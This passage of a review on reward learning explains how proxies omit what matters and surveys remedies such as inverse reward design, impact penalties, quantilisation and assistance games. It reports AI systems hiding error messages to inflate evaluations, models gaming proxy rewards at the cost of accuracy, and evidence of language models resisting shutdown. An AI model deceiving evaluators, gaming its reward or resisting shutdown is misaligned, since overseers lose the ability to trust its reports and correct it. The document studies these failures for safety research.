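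Only the pandemic proxy clearly omits a component. The insulin proxy has the wrong priorities, the traffic and tomato proxies measure the wrong thing, and the chatbot proxy suffers from estimation error. Researchers wrote every proxy except the chatbot's by hand. The pandemic result therefore supports the premise that an optimiser sacrifices what its objective omits, but it does not test whether a learner would have found the weights on everything else. Laidlaw and colleagues outperformed the base policy in every setting by penalising systems for straying too far from that policy.

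### Ratings with hidden reasons

Sometimes a reward model is given a complete answer but not the information that explains why a rater preferred it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean any information that affects the ratings but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the rater is and what instructions the rater was following.

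One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college and can mention a grant for those on low incomes. Suppose four in five students lose 1 unit of value by reading about a grant they cannot get, and one in five gains 20 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units on average. But only 20 per cent of comparisons favour mentioning it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out.

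Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with evenly chosen pairs and unlimited data, a reward model of this kind ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that largely ignores how much each voter cares. They also show that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. But if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the ranking is usually correct. This matches the earlier result for missing components that are unrelated to the measured ones.

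Researchers tested the effect on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The reward model was not given the standard used for each pair. The researchers then gave it pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into harmful replies, and recorded how often it scored the harmful reply higher.

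| Ratings used for training | Harmful reply preferred (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both, with the standard hidden | 25.1 | 68.2 |

The cause was missing information. The reward model had access to both components, since a reader can tell from a reply whether it is harmful, but it lacked the fact that determined which component the rater was weighing. Similarly, the dispatcher's logs lacked the phone calls about who was asleep. The test covered only the reward model's rankings, so it does not show how a chatbot trained on them would have behaved.

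Hidden context can leave traces in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a second kind of reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The answers themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77 per cent for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. A designer could learn from this that something is missing but not what it is, as with the method that Benac and colleagues applied to hospital records.

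### Evaluators who see only part of the result

The people giving feedback may lack information. Lang and colleagues study an assistant that installs software while an evaluator reads only a log of its work. The assistant can suppress error messages. An evaluator who sees no error might suspect the assistant hid one, or assume it never attempted that step. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, the reward model learns to favour hiding errors.

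The opposite can also happen, as in a second example where a successful installation prints no message. An evaluator who sees nothing may conclude that the assistant skipped the installation. The assistant then learns to print a long report that the evaluator would prefer not to read, because the report proves that it did the work.

Lang and colleagues name two behaviours. In deceptive inflation, a system gains by making its results look better than they are. In overjustification, it accepts worse results to avoid being underrated. They prove that if a given situation always looks the same to the evaluator, a policy that looks best but is not must show at least one of these behaviours, compared with a truly optimal policy that does not look best.

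Lang and colleagues then simulated four versions of these examples. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of them. A learner that knew exactly what the evaluator believed on seeing each log found it in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the learner's policy still hid errors. A successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices revealed only an average value for the two outcomes.

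Most of these failures therefore came from a choice model that wrongly assumed evaluators saw everything. The remaining failure came from an unmeasured component, because no comparison could separate two outcomes that looked identical to the evaluators. The examples are deliberately small and their evaluators are simulated. However, Lang and colleagues cite later experiments in which language models developed similar deceptive behaviour when evaluators had limited time or saw only part of the work.

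### Recovering a language model's reward

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models, treating a trained model as the demonstrator. Unusually, they can check the reward that IRL infers, because they chose the reward the model was trained on.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then looked for a reward function that scored the trained models' non-toxic text above the original models' toxic text. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy. When they retrained the original models with these rewards, the results were close to those from the true reward. The smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent under the true reward. The larger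 model's fell from 23.7 to 22.3 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent under the true reward.

The recovered rewards still varied considerably. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of training, and eight of them classified the text about equally well but assigned quite different scores. Some penalised toxic sentences heavily, while others mostly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers see this variety as useful because a developer could choose among the versions. But if the aim is to find out what a particular model learned to value, the variety means that the data aren't enough to determine the answer.

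Patel and colleagues tried to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on "failures", pairs of answers that the learned reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method requires a clearer difference between the scores in these pairs. They prove that this leaves fewer reward functions that fit, but it helps only if the remaining functions are close to the true one.

The distance between recovered and true scores, measured after adjusting for scale, ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2. F1 measures how well a reward classifies text, with 1 as the best score.

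| Method | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures identified with true toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failures identified from the learned reward's own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The method that classified text best recovered a reward further from the true one than standard IRL did. The paper's text describes that method as the closest, but its figures contradict this. The method may have ended up further away because two answers with similar scores can be about equally good, and forcing their scores apart then distorts the reward. Using true labels brought the recovered reward closer to the true one, but an IRL system would not normally have such labels.

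Neither study tests what happens when a component is missing. The models had one main goal, which the researchers knew and which was visible in the text. The remaining errors came from ambiguity and estimation. These errors would probably be harder to spot in a model with many goals that nobody had written down.

### Quality that the score leaves out

Automated tests are a partial objective for software. They check whether a program produces the right output, but maintainers also care whether they can understand a change and build on it later. A coding system trained only on tests gets no reward for making code easy to understand or extend, so it may write code that passes every test but that no maintainer would accept. It might still write clear code if clear code is also easier to get right.

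Some recent systems have scored higher on easily measured qualities without doing better work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an automatic change to a prompt that raised a system's score for matching the expected explanations from 23 to 80 per cent. The system had only copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training lowered a legal model's accuracy on 320 test questions by 43 percentage points, as 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right. The answers also grew longer, cited more sources and used more legal language. During training, the proxy reward had almost no correlation with accuracy. An objective that gives accuracy almost no weight can do as much damage as one that omits it, so the fall in accuracy alone does not show which kind of objective was used.

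*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model whose accuracy fell even though correctness was part of its reward. The developers rewarded the model for searching, citing sources, following a format and giving correct answers. At first, the reward and the share of exactly correct answers rose together. Later, that share fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent while the reward stood at about 0.50. The model could earn points for searching and formatting without answering correctly, and those points were easier to earn.

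## Ways to use a learned objective despite the gaps

A strong optimiser might still use an incomplete objective safely if designers compensated for the gaps. They could supply the missing components, make the system cautious about them, or stop it from disturbing them. They could also correct the objective during use or limit how hard the system optimises. Each remedy relies on an assumption about the unmeasured components and fails when that assumption is wrong.

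### Supplying the missing components

Suppose the company's logs record only minutes, and the company can add one more measurement. The dispatcher's true weights on minutes, euros of toll and units of noise are −1, −2 and −3. The teaching risk, which measures how much of the true weights the recorded features leave out, is 0.96 with minutes alone. Recording tolls would cut it to 0.80 and recording noise would cut it to 0.53, so the company should record noise.

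Haug and colleagues turn this into a procedure. In each round, a teacher gives the learner whichever feature from a fixed list most reduces the teaching risk. The learner then tries again to match the demonstrator. The new feature might be an extra sensor for a car, or advice to a human trainee to watch something they had ignored.

In 100 simulated runs with a list of 70 random features, learners did significantly better under this procedure than when the teacher chose features at random. Another procedure, which simulated the learner's training with every remaining feature, did slightly better, but it took far longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. For the simpler procedure, the teacher needs to know only the kernel of the learner's worldview and the true weights.

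Needing the true weights is a serious limitation. Haug and colleagues point out that a teacher who could provide any feature would provide the reward itself, so they restrict the list of features. The method suits a teacher who knows what matters but has few ways to convey it. It doesn't help with a component the teacher has never thought of.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) require less from the person. Their robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and someone pushes the arm away. To check whether any weights on its existing features would explain the push, the robot estimates β, a number that multiplies the reward in the exponential choice model. If β is low, the push looks nearly random given those features, so the robot infers that a feature is missing and asks for help.

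The person then moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong, directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. Bobu and colleagues call this a feature trace. Every earlier position in a trace should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 39 positions provides 741 comparisons. Ten such traces provide 7,410, plus 90 more from treating all the starting points as equal and all the end points as equal. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot then uses the original push to work out the feature's weight.

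Bobu and colleagues compared this method on a real seven-joint robot arm with an IRL method that learned a neural-network reward from whole demonstrations. The reward learned from traces was closer to the true one in all three tasks, with every amount of data tested. In a later test, 12 people taught features in a simulator. Their features were somewhat worse than an expert's, but still led to better rewards than IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

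Most of the 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues note that someone might know what is missing, such as comfort, without knowing how to demonstrate it. The raw data must also contain the feature in some form. When the robot received both positions and orientations, it learned poorly because of chance correlations between them. The researchers therefore gave it only one or the other. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to ordinary demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately, then shows the robot how to combine them.

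Detecting that something is missing may be the least reliable part. Bobu's *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* gives the rule that if a person seems suboptimal under every hypothesis, the representation is probably wrong. This fits Haug and colleagues' result that good behaviour can look like a mistake to a learner with missing features. But people also make real mistakes, and a missing component doesn't always make them look suboptimal. When noise rose in step with minutes saved, a weight of 0.4 per minute explained all the dispatcher's choices. A robot in that position would have high confidence in its features, so it would never ask whether one was missing.

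### Staying uncertain about the weights

A learner can also keep every set of weights that fits the evidence, instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for rewards that people write by hand. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't mention, and drives through it.

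Alice's reward function was a good choice for the maps she had in mind. A function with a heavy penalty on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so her choice is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote and φ̃ the average feature totals that a robot following them collects on the training maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that if her true weights are w\*, the probability of her writing w̃ is:

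P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

β represents how good the designer is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible w\*. In one approximation, the robot calculates as if it had seen β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃ and applies maximum-entropy IRL. The same caution therefore carries over easily to an objective learned from behaviour. The robot would stay uncertain about the weights in every direction that the logs don't determine.

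The planner must also use this uncertainty. Suppose the learner has a feature for noise, but all the roads in its logs were equally loud. It assigns equal probability to penalties of 0, 1 and 3 per extra unit of noise. The table compares two newly available roads with the usual one.

| Road | Minutes saved | Extra noise | Value at each penalty | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
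| New and quiet | 3 | 0 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New and loud | 10 | 5 | 10, 5, −5 | 3.3 | −5 |

A planner that maximises the average takes the loud road, just as it would with a single penalty of 1.33, so keeping the range makes no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the planner maximise the worst case, which favours the quiet road.

A worst-case planner's choice depends on the reference point, which is scored as zero. If the planner measured everything relative to the loud road, that road would score 0 under every penalty. The usual road would score −10, −5 or 5 and the quiet one −7, −2 or 8, so the planner would choose the loud road, which has the highest worst-case score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The average features from training worked best, which they attribute to their training and test maps being similar. Taking the worst case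 separately at each step was also more reliable than taking it over a whole path.

The tests used maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava. When a robot using the method had an indicator for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided lava, whereas a robot that took Alice's reward literally often drove into it. In another version, two sensors always gave matching readings during training but conflicting readings for lava. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. The hardest version had no terrain indicators, only 50 raw numbers for each square. The cautious robot still avoided most lava if Alice's reward was a simple function of those numbers, but did worse if it first sorted squares into known types, because it could misclassify lava as the target.

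Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. If a planner cannot determine whether the dispatcher liked or disliked noise, it will reject silent vans as readily as loud ones. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible weights, which has the same drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will be essential to ask the designer follow-up questions.

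### Leaving unmeasured things as they are

A system cannot sacrifice the components its objective omits if it never changes them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a simple version of this in Proposition 2. They assume that the system keeps every omitted component at its starting value, and that its proxy gives the true utility of the measured components when the omitted ones have those values. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the system can reach, so any increase in the proxy also increases true utility.

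If their content recommender had to hold diversity and well-being constant, it would finish with a true utility of 19.5 instead of 14.1 from its first starting point, and would reach the maximum of 20 from the second. But the restriction would also preserve bad starting conditions. If diversity and well-being had both started at 1, the system would keep them there and could get no higher than 16.

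The proposition also requires correct weights on the measured components. A planner that had wrongly inferred a preference for long trips would waste time even if it kept the noise constant.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard in practice to hold constant a large and unknown set of components. Researchers have tried to get around this with impact penalties, which discourage changes to the world in general. One such penalty, relative reachability, applies when the system's actions make other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase triggers the penalty because no later action can restore it.

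These penalties also discourage changes that people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more selective approach. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can learn something about their preferences from the state in which it finds those surroundings. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it.

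Shah and colleagues' method is a form of IRL that works from a single state. For each possible set of weights, it adds up the probabilities of all the paths a person might have taken to produce the present state. It then searches for the weights that make that state most likely, and adds the resulting reward to the one the designer specified. They compared the method with two penalties in small simulated worlds.

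| Task | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change in features | Relative reachability | Preferences inferred from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a train supplied with batteries, as specified | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
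| Keep a train supplied with batteries, unspecified | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from the person's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

When penalized for any change, the robot broke the toy train because a broken train stays in the same place. The new method failed only with the distant vase. The person had no reason to go near it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact. When the robot was uncertain about where the person had started, it considered paths the person might have taken past the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase.

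The method also depends on how long the robot believes the person has been there. Two apples in a basket suggest that the person wants apples if they have been there a few minutes, but that they hardly care about apples if they have been there a long time. Overestimating the time did little harm to inferences about what to avoid, because an intact vase is stronger evidence of care the longer the person has been there.

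Shah and colleagues give a more troubling example. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so a robot using this method would not infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor issue for household robots but think it may be important for more capable systems. Their experiments also relied on hand-written features and full knowledge of how the world changes. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state. This makes the approach more practical, but a robot using it would still not infer that people want oxygen.

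### Revising the objective during use

Designers can also give a system one objective for a while, look at the result and then give it another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that in the worst case this gains nothing, because a robot might destroy a great deal of something its objective omits for a tiny gain in what the objective measures. The only sure protection would be to switch the robot off immediately. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces something the objective omits only when this frees resources for what the objective measures.

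Under this assumption, designers can choose a proxy that works for small changes. A component's sensitivity is the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. At the recommender's first starting point, this is 1/4 for revenue and engagement, which are both at 2, and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, which are both at 6. Shifting a little of the resource from the last two to the first two therefore raises true utility. Theorem 3 in the paper generalises this result. If the proxy covers the most sensitive components and values them correctly, any efficient improvement in the proxy also improves true utility, provided the state stays close enough to where it began.

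Under Proposition 4, whether the state stays "close enough" depends on how fast the system changes the world and how often the designers review it. If the system changes the world at a rate of at most ε and the designers review it at intervals of δ, the state can move at most εδ between reviews. That distance must stay within the region where the proxy is reliable. For example, if the region extends 3 units and the system moves the state 1 unit a week, a review every three weeks is enough, but a system a hundred times faster needs one every five hours. Capable optimisers are likely to be fast, so this condition is harder to meet for the systems where designers need it most.

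The best result comes from revising the proxy and also banning side effects. Under Proposition 5, the proxy always covers the most and least sensitive components, while the system holds everything else constant. Suppose the recommender's four components start at 2, 4, 5 and 7, for a total of 18. Balancing the lowest against the highest brings both to 5.43 and the total to 19.86. Balancing the new lowest against one of the new highest raises the total to 19.97, and with further rounds it approaches the maximum of 20.

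Neth objects that this requires designers to measure components that were assumed to be unmeasurable. Different components become important in different states, so designers must be able to measure any of them. To calculate sensitivities, they must also know how much each component contributes to true utility. Neth questions why designers who could do all this would need a proxy.

The objection is decisive for components that nobody can measure, but weaker for ones that are expensive to measure. A delivery company couldn't survey every resident after every trip, but it could survey a few hundred each month and use the answers to adjust the penalty on noise. Using several proxies at once may also help, though Neth notes that they can all omit the same thing.

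### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a less demanding rule. The people in charge build the best proxy available, optimise it, and stop if things start to get worse. They then try to build a better proxy and repeat. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much or which component is responsible.

This rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, since things might get worse from the start, but it limits the damage if people notice quickly. From the recommender's first starting point, an attentive designer would stop it close to the best state.

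Neth mentions two reasons why a decline can be hard to recognise. The harm may appear only after a delay, and something unrelated may be responsible for it. In the case of delay, households with CFC-cooled refrigerators in 1955 could see that their food was keeping better, and they noticed nothing that would have made them stop using them. Conversely, if a heatwave made residents sleep badly, the company might abandon a good route planner.

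The system must also let people switch it off, and Neth warns that it might not. He cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. An optimiser with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, because it can no longer raise its score once it is off. Neth still considers shutdown an easier problem than finding the best proxy for every state. That seems right, but mistakes by a system capable enough to resist shutdown would also be especially harmful.

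### Limiting how hard the system optimises

Staying close to demonstrated behaviour limits the damage from a component missing from the learned objective, even if nobody knows what that component is. For example, if the teaching risk is 0.6 and a planner's feature expectations, including the hidden ones, stay within 0.5 of the demonstrator's, the planner can lose at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 through components the learner cannot see. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for straying from demonstrated behaviour works this way, and it succeeded in all five of their settings.

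Early stopping limits optimisation by ending it before the proxy and the true objective diverge. The peak of Gao and colleagues' curves would have been the ideal place to stop, but they could find it only because they used a second reward model in place of the true objective. If the true objective had a component that nobody measured, designers would have to guess when to stop.

Quantilisation has a clearer guarantee. Jessica Taylor developed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, which announced it in *New paper* (2015). In Taylor's example, a system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash because its objective doesn't penalise one. A quantiliser ranks ordinary actions by the proxy and picks randomly from the top fraction q, choosing each action with probability proportional to how common it ordinarily is.

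Suppose a dispatcher's ordinary routes carry an average unmeasured cost of 0.6, and the planner picks from the best tenth. It takes any given route at most 1/0.1 = 10 times as often as the dispatcher did. If D(a) is the ordinary probability of route a, Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability and c(a) is the hidden cost, which is never negative, then:

average hidden cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ 10 D(a)c(a) = 10 × 0.6 = 6

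The cost reaches 6 only if the best tenth of routes each have a hidden cost of 6 and the other routes have none. If noise were unrelated to a route's score, the average would stay at 0.6. Picking from the best hundredth would raise the limit to 60, so a smaller fraction is worth using only if the extra minutes saved justify the extra risk. The calculation gives no limit for a planner that invents routes the dispatcher never used.

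The guarantee requires a limit on how much hidden benefit an action can have (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). Suppose some routes have a hidden benefit of up to 0.2, perhaps because they pass a shop that needs the delivery lights. These benefits could offset larger losses on other routes in the ordinary average of 0.6, so the limit for the best tenth rises from 6 to 7.8. If hidden benefits are unlimited, the possible loss is too, and copying the demonstrator is the only strategy with a guarantee.

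Carey also shows that adding an imitation bonus to the score does not give the same protection. When actions are continuous, a planner that always picks the highest-scoring action can choose one that the demonstrator would almost never take.

The method also assumes that the demonstrator's own behaviour does little hidden harm. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people may forget to mention some failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That is reasonable for noise, which the dispatcher was avoiding, but less reasonable for CFCs, because ordinary purchases were doing the damage. The assumption can also fail when the demonstrator responds to something unrecorded, such as residents' calls about who is asleep, because a planner that samples from the same routes would not receive the calls.

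Carey tested quantilisers on three computer games with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, though the aim was to keep moving without falling. Quantilisers outperformed full optimisers in all three games. But they substantially outperformed simple imitation only in the hopping game, and only when picking from the best hundredth of the demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three where the theory guaranteed anything. The networks only approximated the ideal quantiliser, so errors in learning may have outweighed the benefit.

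Sequences of decisions need extra care because a planner that picks from the best tenth of options at each of three junctions could make a particular route 1,000 times as common as before. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for many-step decisions and shows that computing it isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. Scale can cause a similar problem. A route that does little harm when one van uses it could do serious harm if a single system sent a thousand vans along it on the same night, and a record of individual trips would not show this.

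### Letting the person decide

In an assistance game, such as cooperative IRL, the system tries to maximise the person's reward but stays uncertain about that reward while acting. This uncertainty gives the system a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

Suppose a planner thinks a new road is equally likely to be worth 10 or −5 to the dispatcher. Taking the road without asking is worth 2.5 on average. Asking first is worth 5 on average if the dispatcher knows the answer and rejects the road when it is bad, so deferring is the better choice by the planner's own calculation. This also makes the stopping rule more workable, because a system that expects to learn from being switched off has less reason to resist.

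These benefits disappear if the planner's hypotheses leave out the missing component. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method cannot be expected to work unless the planner gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For instance, if the robot described terrain by its colour, probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would capture what Alice wanted. Similarly, in an assistance game, a planner that considers only weights on minutes, and has learned from enough logs to settle on 0.4, will assign a high probability to the loud new road being worth +4. It will therefore expect to gain little from asking whether to take the road, even though the road is really worth −5.

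Even if the dispatcher objects, the planner may not draw the right conclusion. Its model predicts that the dispatcher will reject a road worth +4 on only 2 per cent of nights, so it could dismiss a single objection as a slip. Three objections in a row would have a probability of about 6 in a million. A well-designed planner should then treat them as evidence that its features are wrong, rather than that the dispatcher is, as Bobu and colleagues' robot does when it cannot explain a push. An assistance game therefore needs a way to detect that all its hypotheses are wrong. It also needs a person who knows about the harm. People buying refrigerators in 1955 could not have objected to the damage to the ozone layer, because nobody knew about it yet.

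The table matches the remedies to the five reasons a component can go unmeasured.

| Why the weight is missing | Remedies that could help | Remedies likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The raw data contain the component, but no feature stands for it | Feature teaching or feature traces | Uncertainty about the weights on existing features only |
| The demonstrator saw it, but nobody recorded it | An extra sensor, or asking the demonstrator | Feature traces, because the data hold nothing to learn from, and quantilisation, if past routes depended on the missing facts |
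| It never varied | Worst-case planning, if the learner has a feature for it, or keeping it constant | Inferring preferences from the present state, as with the distant vase |
| The demonstrator did not know about it or could not affect it | Impact penalties, if the system's model of the world includes it, and revising the objective once someone discovers the harm | Asking the demonstrator, inferring preferences from the present state, and quantilisation if ordinary behaviour is already harmful |
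| It always moved together with another component | Worst-case planning over both weights, or asking about cases where the two come apart | Feature teaching, because the learner may already have both features |
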